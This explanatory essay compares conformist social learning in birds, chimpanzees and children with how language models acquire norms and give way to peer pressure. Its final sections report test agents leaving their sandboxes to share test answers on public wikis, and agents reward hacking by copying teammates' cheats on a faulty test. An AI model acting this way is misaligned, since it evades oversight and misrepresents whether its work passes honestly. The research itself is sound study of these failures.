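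I think the reply succeeds on the preference rule and shows that the demonstrator problem is narrower than it first appeared. But it also concedes that a sigmoid can arise without any preference for the majority, so the curve is good evidence of a pattern of adoption but weaker evidence of its cause. In *Cultural conformity generates extremely stable traditions in bird song*, Lachlan, Ratmann and Nowicki (2018) fitted simulations to the songs of 615 swamp sparrows and inferred a conformist bias strong enough for some syllables to last more than 500 years. They add that the bias could arise from a simple process: birds first learn more syllables than they keep, then drop some of them. This process would not require a bird to know what the majority sings.

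### The same formula in model training

Several steps in training and using a language model have this mathematical form, but they differ in whose share enters the formula and what sets the exponent.

| Process | Share that enters the formula | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Social learning | Share of the group that shows the behaviour | *f* |
| Pretraining, at the lowest possible loss | Share of comparable passages that give the answer | 1 |
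| Preference training, if the model starts evenly split | Share of raters who prefer the answer | 1/*β* |
| Sharpening through a taste for familiar text | The model's own starting probability | 1 + *α*/*β* |
| Choosing a token at temperature *T* | The model's probability for that token | 1/*T* |

As before, *β* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and *α* is the strength of raters' preference for familiar text. The sharpening row applies when two answers are equal in quality.

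Judging by the exponents, pretraining resembles linear copying, while post-training can resemble conformist transmission. With a *β* of 0.1, preference training corresponds to an *f* of 10, far higher than any in the table of rounds above. With a *β* of 2, it corresponds to an *f* of one half, and the model gives the answer preferred by 60% of raters only 55% of the time, which Claidière and colleagues would call weak conformity.

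The comparison fits less well when the model starts with a strong preference, because that preference can outweigh a modest majority of raters. Similarly, the finches with strong colour preferences kept to the colour they preferred.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the closest counterpart to the zoo study. Their models exaggerated the larger group's share, while the zoo's visitors did not exaggerate the majority on display. The models did so even after supervised fine-tuning alone, so the formulas don't fully predict the results of actual training.

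In cultural evolution, conformist transmission has its largest effects after many rounds. A single model goes through post-training only once, but later models may learn from its output. Suppose that people are split 60/40 on a question, and that post-training squares the odds of the majority answer in each model's training text. If each new model learned only from the previous model's answers, the majority's share would rise to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, as in the table of rounds. If half of each new corpus still came from people split 60/40, the majority's share of the corpus would settle at 75%, and the models would give the majority answer 90% of the time. The human text would act like a steady flow of immigrants with other habits. Both cases are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real proportions and each company changes its training from one model to the next.

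The formulas are similar, but that is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Any process that raises odds to a power greater than 1 will favour the more common option, just as different kinds of learning can produce an S-shaped curve. For example, when raters prefer familiar text, the more common answer gains even though nobody has counted how many people hold each view.

### Text, sources and payoffs

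The evolutionary argument for copying the majority assumes a learner that watches others in its own surroundings. A young great tit sees another bird push the door of a puzzle box and leave with a worm. A language model learns instead from text, in which prolific writers count for more. If 10% of a population shared a view and each wrote ten times as much about it as each person who disagreed, their view would fill more than half the text, and sharpening could then make a minority's opinion the model's usual answer. Repeated and paraphrased articles also make a majority less informative, because they are not independent. But writers can explain why they do something, which a great tit cannot, so a learner can get far more information about reasons from text than from watching others open a puzzle box.

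Animals can also be selective about whom they copy. The vervets with the peanuts favoured high-ranking companions, and a person can ask a doctor rather than a crowd. A model in training cannot choose its sources, because developers decide which documents and raters it learns from. The loss formula also applies equally to sentences by careful and careless writers.

The most important difference for learning reasons may be that a model gets no payoff from the norm. A bird that copies a bad technique goes hungry, so it has evidence about the technique that doesn't depend on how many others use it. In *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs*, an experiment with 144 wild-caught great tits, birds that moved to a changed environment could also learn from the rewards they saw others get. A model may achieve just as low a loss by learning a harmful norm as by learning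 a good one, because the harm falls on other people. That harm affects training only if someone writes about it or a rater marks the answer down. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is closer to the bird's situation, since a program that fails its tests gets a low score however many programmers would have written it that way. But there is no comparable test for questions such as whether someone may open a missing friend's diary.

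## How people learn norms without knowing the reasons

People also pick up many norms without any test of whether they are justified. A child who learns to keep her elbows off the table never finds out what would happen if everyone put their elbows there, and most adults couldn't tell her. People don't know the reason for every norm they follow, so it would be unfair to expect a language model to. Experiments on copying and moral judgment give a rough idea of how much people understand about what they learn from others.

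### Useless steps

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed a puzzle box to 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 three- and four-year-olds at nurseries in Scotland. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box and poked a stick into the hole underneath, where it hit a barrier. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. Only the steps at the front were needed to get the reward. Each learner tried both an opaque box and a transparent one, which let them see the stick hit the barrier. The researchers recorded the share of each learner's pokes that went into the top hole.

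| Learners | Opaque box (median) | Transparent box (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step, poking the top of the box, only when they had never seen inside it. They probably understood why the step was pointless, because in separate tests they usually chose a rake that would touch a piece of food over one that would miss it, and avoided food behind a clear barrier. The children copied the step whether or not they had seen inside the box, though other experiments suggest that children of this age can also tell which actions matter.

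The children may have copied because they thought they were supposed to. In a pilot, some children had told the experimenter that copying her was the point of the game, so in the main experiment she told children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, and left the room. They still copied her, and typically put the bolt and door back before calling her in.

Psychologists call this overimitation, copying the visibly useless steps of a demonstration along with the useful ones. Adults do it too. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues put a transparent box of the same kind among the visitors' games at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor performed the useless steps, opened the box, laughed at the note inside and moved on. Of 100 people who watched and then got the note out themselves, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps.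 Only 18 of 121 people who had not watched did anything similar. Adults copied about as much as children, and nobody realised it was an experiment.

How often people overimitate depends on the task. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, note that about 60% of studies had used Horner and Whiten's box. They instead asked children in France and Serbia to lift a small bucket out of a jar with a pipe cleaner and a piece of string. Some children watched an adult loop the string around the jar for no reason and then bend the pipe cleaner into a hook. Only about a third of these children copied the loop.

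### Why children copy them

Derek Lyons and colleagues proposed that children automatically assume an adult's deliberate actions are necessary for the result. In their experiments, children kept copying useless steps after an experimenter had told them not to do anything silly, and even when the extra steps could make them lose a race.

This explanation works less well for older children and simple objects. For *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) showed 94 children aged five to eight how to do tasks such as taking a toy out of a box, but included a pointless action, such as tapping the lid twice. Afterwards the children rated each action from sensible to silly. They tended to rate the pointless actions they had copied as sillier than the ones they had left out. The difference was only just statistically significant, but mistaken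 beliefs about what the actions did would have produced the opposite pattern.

Marsh and colleagues also found that children copied an average of 2.9 out of 5 pointless actions from a demonstrator sitting opposite them, but only 1.2 from one on video. This fits the idea that children copy to get on with someone or be like them. But the zoo visitors copied a stranger who had already walked away.

Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested more directly whether children copy useless steps to get on with the demonstrator. Five- and six-year-olds watched one adult (the bully) tear up another's drawing, and a third (the helper) give the victim a new sheet to colour. Then either the bully or the helper showed the children how to get a marble out of a transparent box, including some useless steps. The children copied these steps as much from the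 bully as from the helper. The other of the two then got a marble out without the useless steps. After that, both groups copied less, and only the children who had first been taught by the helper still performed more useless steps than children who had seen no demonstration. Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children at first copy without considering whether to, and that social motives influence their copying once they know they have a choice.

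A third explanation is that children think they are learning a norm. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, taught 95 three- and five-year-olds games with a useless step, such as turning a clock hand on a separate box before releasing a marble that rang a bell. With some children the experimenter called the whole sequence "daxing", and with others she said she was going to ring the bells. A puppet then played, once with the useless step and once without it.

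When the puppet left the step out, children clearly objected 29% of the time, mostly by saying things like "you must do it like this". They hardly ever objected when the puppet included it. They objected more often if the game was "daxing", and some did so after the puppet had already produced the result without the step. Mistaken beliefs about cause and effect can't easily explain those late objections. A wish to be like the experimenter can't easily explain them either, because it would give a child no reason to care what a puppet does.

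So children can learn a norm from a couple of demonstrations and enforce it on others without hearing a reason for it. But they haven't always missed a reason. If "daxing" is a game, turning the clock hand is part of playing it, and a child who insists on it understands the only justification there is. Children's objections to skipping this step are harder to defend when the experimenter had only said that she would ring the bells. Keupp and colleagues suggest that children may be too quick to see norms where none exist.

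Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues review 54 studies in *‘Over-imitation’* and conclude that beliefs about causes, social motives and norms all contribute to children's copying, depending on the task. They also warn that playful experiments run by friendly adults may exaggerate how much children copy in daily life. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, six- and seven-year-olds copied an inefficient method more when they couldn't see how a box worked, and when someone had taught the demonstrator to use it. Copying can be sensible in those circumstances, because a step that looks useless is more likely to have a hidden purpose.

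### A faster wheel

A group can even improve a technique that its members don't understand. In an experiment in Lille, students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Each student had five tries and passed the last two settings, with their results, to the next student in a chain of five. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour among the first students to 146 among the last, close to the maximum of about 154. When tested on which of two wheels would be faster, the first students averaged 4.6 out of 10 and the last averaged 4.5, while guessing would have given about 3.3.

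Two factors determine the wheel's speed. Weights near the axle make it easier to spin, and off-centre weights can give it a better start. In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor learned more about that factor and less about the other, probably because they stopped trying the wheels that would have revealed it. So even a correct reason can hold learners back if they treat it as the whole explanation.

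Others dispute how little the students understood. François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in Lyon and found that understanding improved along with the wheels. They credit technical reasoning, the ability to think about the physical properties of objects, often without being able to put those thoughts into words. Olivier Morin, quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, says the students in Lille didn't tinker at random, since they avoided settings that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, with 90 participants in Gothenburg, which found the same general trends in speed. Högberg and colleagues argue that the experiment records what people do with the wheel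 and cannot show how they think about it.

Reasoning and copying probably work together. In a computer-based task in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), people's reasoning was important in producing innovations, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time.

The wheel experiment shows that a good practice can spread and improve without an accurate explanation. But the students knew the speed of every wheel. A village that changes its rules about lending or marriage has no such measure of the effects, which may take decades to appear. So a norm's survival over many generations is weaker evidence that it works well than a wheel setting's survival is.

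### Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it?

The best-known evidence that people respond to the reasons for norms comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel's *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983). Turiel and colleagues asked children whether acts such as hitting a classmate or wearing pyjamas to school would be all right if the teacher allowed them or there were no rule against them. Most children, including many preschoolers, said that hitting would still be wrong, often because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine. Larry Nucci later put similar questions to Amish and Mennonite children. Most said that working on a Sunday would be all right if God had made no rule against it, but that hitting would still be wrong.

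This is close to the first of the five marks of grasp, making exceptions when the reason for a norm no longer applies. A teacher's permission removes the reason for a dress code, but it doesn't make a punch hurt less. A child who had learned only that adults disapprove of breaking the dress code and of punching would have no basis for treating them differently.

However, children might pick up the difference between moral rules and conventions from how adults talk. Parents tend to say "that hurts her" about hitting and "we don't wear that to school" about clothes. A child could learn which acts go with which kind of scolding, and answer Turiel's questions correctly without working out why permission makes some acts acceptable and not others. Less familiar acts are a better test because children are less likely to have heard adults scold anyone for them.

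In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Daniel Kelly and colleagues objected that research in Turiel's tradition had mostly used schoolyard harms, and they tested other kinds on adults. In one story, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor. Far more people accepted the whipping if it happened 300 years ago, when it was customary and legal, than if it happened on a modern ship. People were also more willing to accept abusive military training if the authorities had approved it. Their views on harm therefore depended on authority and custom.

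Paulo Sousa and colleagues repeated a version of the study and asked people to explain their answers. In their reply, *The Morality of Harm* (2009), they argue that people condemn harm regardless of authority when they also see it as unjust or as violating someone's rights. This would explain the soldier case fairly well, since rough treatment may prepare soldiers for capture by an enemy. Official approval suggests that the training has such a purpose, so a reason tracker should take the approval into account.

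The whipping is harder to explain this way, because it hurt just as much 300 years ago. Some people may have been judging how much to blame an officer who knew no other way to keep order, rather than whether the practice was right. Others may have accepted the custom of the time. The evidence supports a modest version of Turiel's claim, in which even young children distinguish harm from rule-breaking in simple cases, but custom can still influence what adults think of serious harm.

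### Verdicts without reasons

Another sign that people understand a norm is that they act on the reason they give for it, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that they often don't. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said it was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many dropped one reason after another but kept their verdict, and some admitted they couldn't explain it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he concluded that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards,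 much as a lawyer defends a client.

In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman gave a simpler explanation: many people don't believe the story. They doubt that siblings could be sure of avoiding harm, whatever the narrator says. That doubt is a good reason to disapprove even if an interviewer insists that everything turned out well, just as driving home drunk is wrong even if the driver hits nobody. When Royzman and colleagues set aside people who doubted that the act was harmless or who held that breaking such a norm is wrong in itself, they found almost no dumbfounding.

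But agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that the verdict depends on it, as Cillian McHugh and colleagues pointed out in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020). They checked whether people mentioned harm without prompting and applied the same standard to other activities that might cause harm. Few people did both consistently, and some again kept their verdict while admitting that they had no reason for it.

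Neither side has shown how common dumbfounding is in ordinary moral life. Haidt chose stories that remove the usual reasons for a strong taboo, but in everyday cases people usually have a reason available, so it's harder to tell whether that reason produced their verdict. If McHugh and colleagues are right, though, a person can sincerely cite a relevant reason without being guided by it.

### What does a person like me do here?

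This kind of behaviour is central to the theory of human norms that Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues present in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In their theory, people usually decide what to do by in effect asking what a person like them does in a situation like this, and rarely by calculating consequences or reasoning from principles. The question comes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. Leibo and colleagues propose that the brain answers it by completing a pattern, using memories of similar situations and of what other people approved or punished, and they compare this with the way a language model continues a text.

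A guest at a funeral lowers her voice because she recognises the occasion and does what mourners do, without first working out that loud talk would distress the family. If a child asks why she is whispering, she will probably mention the family's feelings, and on this theory she has also learned to give such explanations when people ask. A norm that people can state in words also has some direct influence, because someone can recall the rule and respond to it as part of the situation.

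If the theory is right, people and language models differ less than they seem, and nobody should fault a model merely for completing patterns. A developer who wanted a model to behave well would pay most attention to the role and setting it responds to, and to whose approval shaped its responses. A model would also have no single standard of good conduct to discover, since what is appropriate at a funeral in one community may be offensive in another.

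The theory is less able to explain people who criticise their own community. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers, some of whom owned slaves. Someone guided by what respectable people in Pennsylvania did would not have written it. The settlers argued that the rule of treating others as we would like to be treated makes no exception for descent or colour. The local meeting passed the protest to higher meetings, which took no action, and the Quakers of Philadelphia didn't forbid their members to own slaves until 1776.

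Leibo and colleagues could reply that the four men were completing a different pattern, since they had known the golden rule from childhood. But the slaveholders had known it from childhood too, so the theory would have to explain why these four applied the rule to slaves when so many others didn't, and why the argument eventually persuaded people who had strong social reasons to ignore it. The obvious explanation is that the rule's justification covers slaves as much as anyone else, and that some people saw this. If seeing this also counts as completing a pattern, then completing patterns can include responding to reasons, and the theory still has to distinguish tracking reasons from tracking frequency.

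### Imitation and innovation

The Germantown protest applied an old rule to people whom most of the rule's followers had left out. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, doubt that language models could take a comparable step with physical objects. They distinguish imitation, which passes on what people already know, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with the world. They describe language models as very good imitators and a way of spreading human knowledge, like writing or libraries.

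Their experiment asked people to solve practical problems without the usual tool. For example, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee but has no cardboard sleeve. The options are a coffee lid, which people associate with the sleeve but which wouldn't help; a plant pot, which would help; and a succulent, which is irrelevant. In a separate task, participants only had to say which object went best with the usual tool.

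| Participants | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged three to seven | 88% | 85% |
| 30 adults | 85% | 96% |

Yiu and colleagues put the same questions to five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. The models did almost as well as people at saying what goes together but much worse at solving the problems, where they tended to choose the lid again. In related work, four-year-olds experimented with a machine that lit up when they put certain blocks on it, and worked out which blocks made it light up. Language models given the children's observations in words struggled to do the same.

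Choosing the plant pot requires ignoring what usually goes with coffee and considering what the sleeve is for. Applying a norm sometimes requires the same step. For example, the office sign-in sheet doesn't look like a line but serves the same purpose.

The children in this experiment succeeded, but they only had to choose among three objects. Children often can't come up with a solution themselves, even when they can recognise or copy it. When Frick and colleagues gave 208 children aged five to twelve the jar and the pipe cleaner, only 32% thought of making a hook, and few of those under ten did. Most of the others made one after watching an adult do it.

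The results for models are also old. Yiu and colleagues put the word "yet" in their subtitle, and the systems they tested are several generations behind current ones, so the scores don't show what models can do now. A new test would need new problems, because recent models may have been trained on text about the coffee cup and the plant pot.

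## Whether models conform to a group during a conversation

Language models, like people, can set aside a norm they have learned when a group disagrees with it. A model that normally labels reading a friend's diary as wrong may label it acceptable if the prompt includes a report that five other people see nothing wrong with it. The conversation does not change the model's parameters, so the model keeps the norm it learned in training and will label the act as wrong again in the next conversation without that report.

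Conformity of this kind isn't direct evidence of how a model acquired its norms, because a verdict learned purely from frequency can be very hard to shift, and a model that tracks reasons should sometimes change its answer when others disagree. But peer pressure can show how hard a trained verdict is to shift, and whether the model abandons it because of how many peers disagree or because of what they say.

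### Asch's lines and missing words

Most of these tests follow Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Each participant sat with seven to nine people who were secretly working for Asch. One after another, everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On some rounds Asch's helpers, who spoke first, all gave the same plainly wrong answer. The participants went along with them about 32% of the time, as Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani recount in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). When one helper gave the right answer, the figure fell to 5.5%.

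In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) replaced Asch's line comparisons with filling in missing words, a task closer to what language models do. They gave six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, ten sentences that each had a missing word. Each model first filled each blank 100 times. It then chose between two candidate words in multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

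When the model often wrote both words by itself, one participant raised the share of the word it wrote less often by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. Nearly all of the increase came by the fifth participant. The models also moved towards words they had never written, but only if the meaning was close to that of the word they wrote most often. Ten participants raised the share of a near-synonym by 30 points but did not raise the share of a word with a quite different meaning.

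The number of participants mattered up to a point. They gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show how much a good reason would have added. It also can't show whether the models were responding to the participants or just to repetition of the word, because each extra participant added the word to the prompt one more time.

Hu and Qu (2026) tested that possibility in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* by removing the speakers. Six small open models answered a question, read some added text and answered again.

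| Added text | Correct answers the models gave up |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The same wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same wrong answer from a panel of six experts | 79.4% |

Attributing the lines to people made the models slightly less likely to switch. In some comparisons, repeating one line was more persuasive than adding new speakers. The dispute over great tits also involved whether a learner counted acts or individuals. These models have at most nine billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. But without a control like this, a researcher running an Asch-style test can mistake the effect of repeated text for the influence of a majority.

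### More peers or better reasons

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, varied the number of peers and what they said. On a broad multiple-choice exam, one wrong peer made 23 open models give up 11.2% of their correct answers on average, and four wrong peers made them give up 22.8%. The four-peer figure rose only to 24.9% when the peers added a brief reason, and fell to 18.6% when they expressed great certainty instead.

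This suggests that the number of others who give an answer influences models much more than the reasons offered for it. But every reason in the comparison supported a wrong answer, so these reasons would have persuaded neither a model that weighs reasons well nor one that ignores them.

In subjects such as mathematics, models that reasoned step by step kept 77.9% of their correct answers when peers were wrong, compared with 70.7% without reasoning. They also accepted more corrections from peers who were right (72.5%, up from 62.9%). In subjects that depend on recall, reasoning made no reliable difference. So these models could partly tell a correct majority from an incorrect one when they could check the answer themselves.

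Peers' reasoning can also change answers without improving them. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), Hao, Wu and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions, and followed up on those where the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without any input from peers, a copy changed its answer in 37% of cases. Of the 3,277 cases in which the copy kept its answer, it switched in 960 after seeing only its peers' answers, and in another 487 only when it also saw their reasoning. Among those 487 switches, 146 were from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. In an example from *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), several peers each defended the correct answer in one sentence, but the model sided with a lone opponent who argued for a wrong answer in five.

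*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by showing a model the answer alone, the reasoning alone, both, or neither. In a Qwen model, the effects of the answer and the reasoning were additive on questions about values as well as knowledge, but this was not true of every model.

Few of these experiments involve moral questions. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models, including GPT-4o, that most respondents or leading experts favoured a particular answer, without saying why. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their mistakes when the endorsed answer was right and abandoned 31.8% of their correct answers when it was wrong. On moral questions, the two rates were almost equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%.

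Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral pressure in either direction. But the models initially got only 50.3% of the two-option moral questions right, which is about chance. A model that can't tell which answer is right has no basis for telling a good endorsement from a bad one, so the result may reflect the difficulty or format of these questions. One model wrote that staying up late to help a boss was "commonly accepted in professional settings, suggesting it is morally acceptable". Here the model explicitly inferred that something is moral from how commonly people accept it, although its stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

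### Blue groups, green groups and credentials

Soffer and colleagues kept the number of peers constant and varied who they were. Twelve open models answered questions on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines, after seeing seven peers agree on a wrong answer. The prompt placed the model and its peers in the same group or in different ones. Some groups were identified only by a colour, while others separated AI systems from humans or one family of models from another. In some versions an eighth peer, the ally, gave the correct answer. When the peers had no group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

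| Who gives the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Having an ally stopped most of Asch's participants from conforming but had little effect on these models, and an ally from the other group made them more likely to follow their own group's mistake. When only colours distinguished the groups, the models followed a wrong majority from the other group just 4.2% of the time. Human majorities were an exception, as the models followed them about as often as they followed unlabelled peers.

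Neither the number of peers nor their reasons can explain these differences, since there were always seven wrong peers and none gave a reason. Ignoring irrelevant details is one of the five marks of grasp, and the models failed to do so, because being in the blue group has no bearing on the length of a line. Resisting the green group's wrong answer did not show grasp either, because the models had not found the mistake.

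Credentials had a larger effect. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when the prompt labelled its members "safety-aligned" and 6.2% when it labelled them as not safety-aligned. A safety credential is poor evidence of skill at logic puzzles, though it might be a reason to think a peer honest. When the models reasoned step by step, conformity to unlabelled peers fell by half, to 6.7%, and most of the group effects disappeared.

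### Evidence or acceptance

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two motives for going along with a group. In informational conformity, a person takes other people's answers as evidence of what is correct. In normative conformity, a person wants to be accepted or avoid conflict, and may privately disagree. Informational conformity is compatible with reason tracking, but wanting to be accepted has no bearing on whether the group's answer is correct.

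In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with a question that has no correct answer. Each of six models took part in an imaginary meeting of 20 people who were voting on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. In the prompt, the researchers gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several colleagues preferred the other. They changed one detail at a time and ran each version 120 times.

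Four of the six models switched to their colleagues' fruit more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public ballot, but switched much more often when the vote would also count in its performance review. Five models switched more often when the prompt said that the colleagues had inspected the room's wall colour and lighting. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, did not respond to its colleagues in any version.

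A public ballot provides no information about fruit, so the models that responded to it weren't only treating their colleagues as evidence. But this doesn't show that they wanted acceptance, because a model trained on many descriptions of meetings could continue this one by doing what a person probably would. Giving way to colleagues over a piece of fruit is also reasonable, and the same model might not give way on a matter of conscience. Even the colleagues who had seen the room never explained their choice, so the experiment tests whether models trust better-informed people, but not how they respond to those people's reasons.

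Bito and colleagues also examined the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B just before it voted. They calculated how the activations changed between a secret and a public ballot, and between uninformed and informed colleagues. The two changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers, then quickly became more alike in the last five. This suggests the model represents a public ballot and informed colleagues differently. But any two sentences on different subjects would probably change the activations in different directions, even in a model with a single mechanism for conforming. To find separate mechanisms, researchers would have to alter the activations in one of these directions and check whether only one kind of conformity changed. The analysis covers one model, and Bito and colleagues describe it as ongoing.

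Activations might also reveal whether a model that gives in has changed its view or only its answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for traces of the original premise in four models that had given in to their peers, and found a strong trace in one and almost none in another. But in two of the four, mentioning an alternative weakened the trace about as much as giving in did, so a weak trace is not good evidence that a model has changed its view.

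### Copying on a public wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found they could edit some small German wikis from inside their sandboxes. They used the wikis to pass one another questions and answers from a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied the edits made under 1,201 usernames.

The agents copied roughly in proportion to what they could see. If two in ten of the latest usernames contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put it in theirs. They copied page choices, spelling and number formats in the same way. This is linear copying rather than conformist transmission. The wiki agents each saw a different page at a different moment, so their choices could vary as a group even if no single agent's choice was random. This could explain how they matched proportions when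 GPT-4o could not reproduce a requested 70/30 split.

For a choice between two forms, A and B, the researchers fitted this formula:

P(A) = *μ*ₐ + (1 − *μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ) × *ρ*

Here *ρ* is A's share of the examples on the page, *μ*ₐ is the probability that an agent writes A after seeing only B, and *μ*ᵦ is the probability that it writes B after seeing only A. De Marzo and colleagues interpret these two minimum rates as the model's own habits. For example, an agent that saw only "confirmed" in lowercase still wrote it in capitals 14% of the time. The habits were weaker for terms invented on the wiki, which no agent could have learned in training.

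This is the clearest case in which copying during a task reveals something about training. If agents kept copying from one another, A's share would settle at *μ*ₐ / (*μ*ₐ + *μ*ᵦ) wherever it started. With minimum rates of 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B, A would end up at 80% even if every early page used B. Claidière and colleagues calculated the same kind of drift for the zoo's visitors. Even a weak trained preference can eventually prevail over a local custom if it is stronger than the opposing preference.

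The number of other agents had little influence of its own. Among equally visible pages, those with fifty authors were no more likely to attract a newcomer than those with a few. Visibility had a larger effect. Among pages with similar numbers of authors, a page with ten lines in the list of recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as a page with one line. The study doesn't show whether the agents were tracking frequency or reasons, because most of these choices were conventions, for which the two coincide. Nobody recorded what the agents read, so their exposure is also inferred from what was on the wiki at the time.

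### Cheating in teams

Following a teammate who breaks a rule is harder to defend. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed agents not to write code specially to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The first rule has an obvious justification, since passing a test by a trick doesn't show that the program works.

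Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
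| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One cheat accounted for most of the difference, so it did not take a majority to influence the agents. Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

Rejecting the cheat gave little protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents copied the cheat, down from 96%.

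Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the record as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Acceptance would be a poor reason to copy a cheat, because the agents knew that "accepted" meant only that the code had passed the visible tests. The record also contains a working method, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. Most of the copying therefore didn't depend on a teammate having cheated first.

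Reasons had some effect. A note admitting that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in Luna. In a team whose record had no labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When the cheater recommended the cheat in a chat message, 53 did. When an honest teammate instead sent a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 18. But besides giving a reason, the warning reminded agents of the rule and showed that a teammate disapproved, so the results don't show which of these mattered. A warning that expressed disapproval without a reason would help to separate them. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

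Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Seeing honest work fail added to the pressure to cheat. In a related test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty.

The cheating carried over to new problems mainly within the same conversation. Having seen an accepted cheat on the first problem raised the rate of cheating on a second one, where the record was empty, from 32% to 70%. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated.

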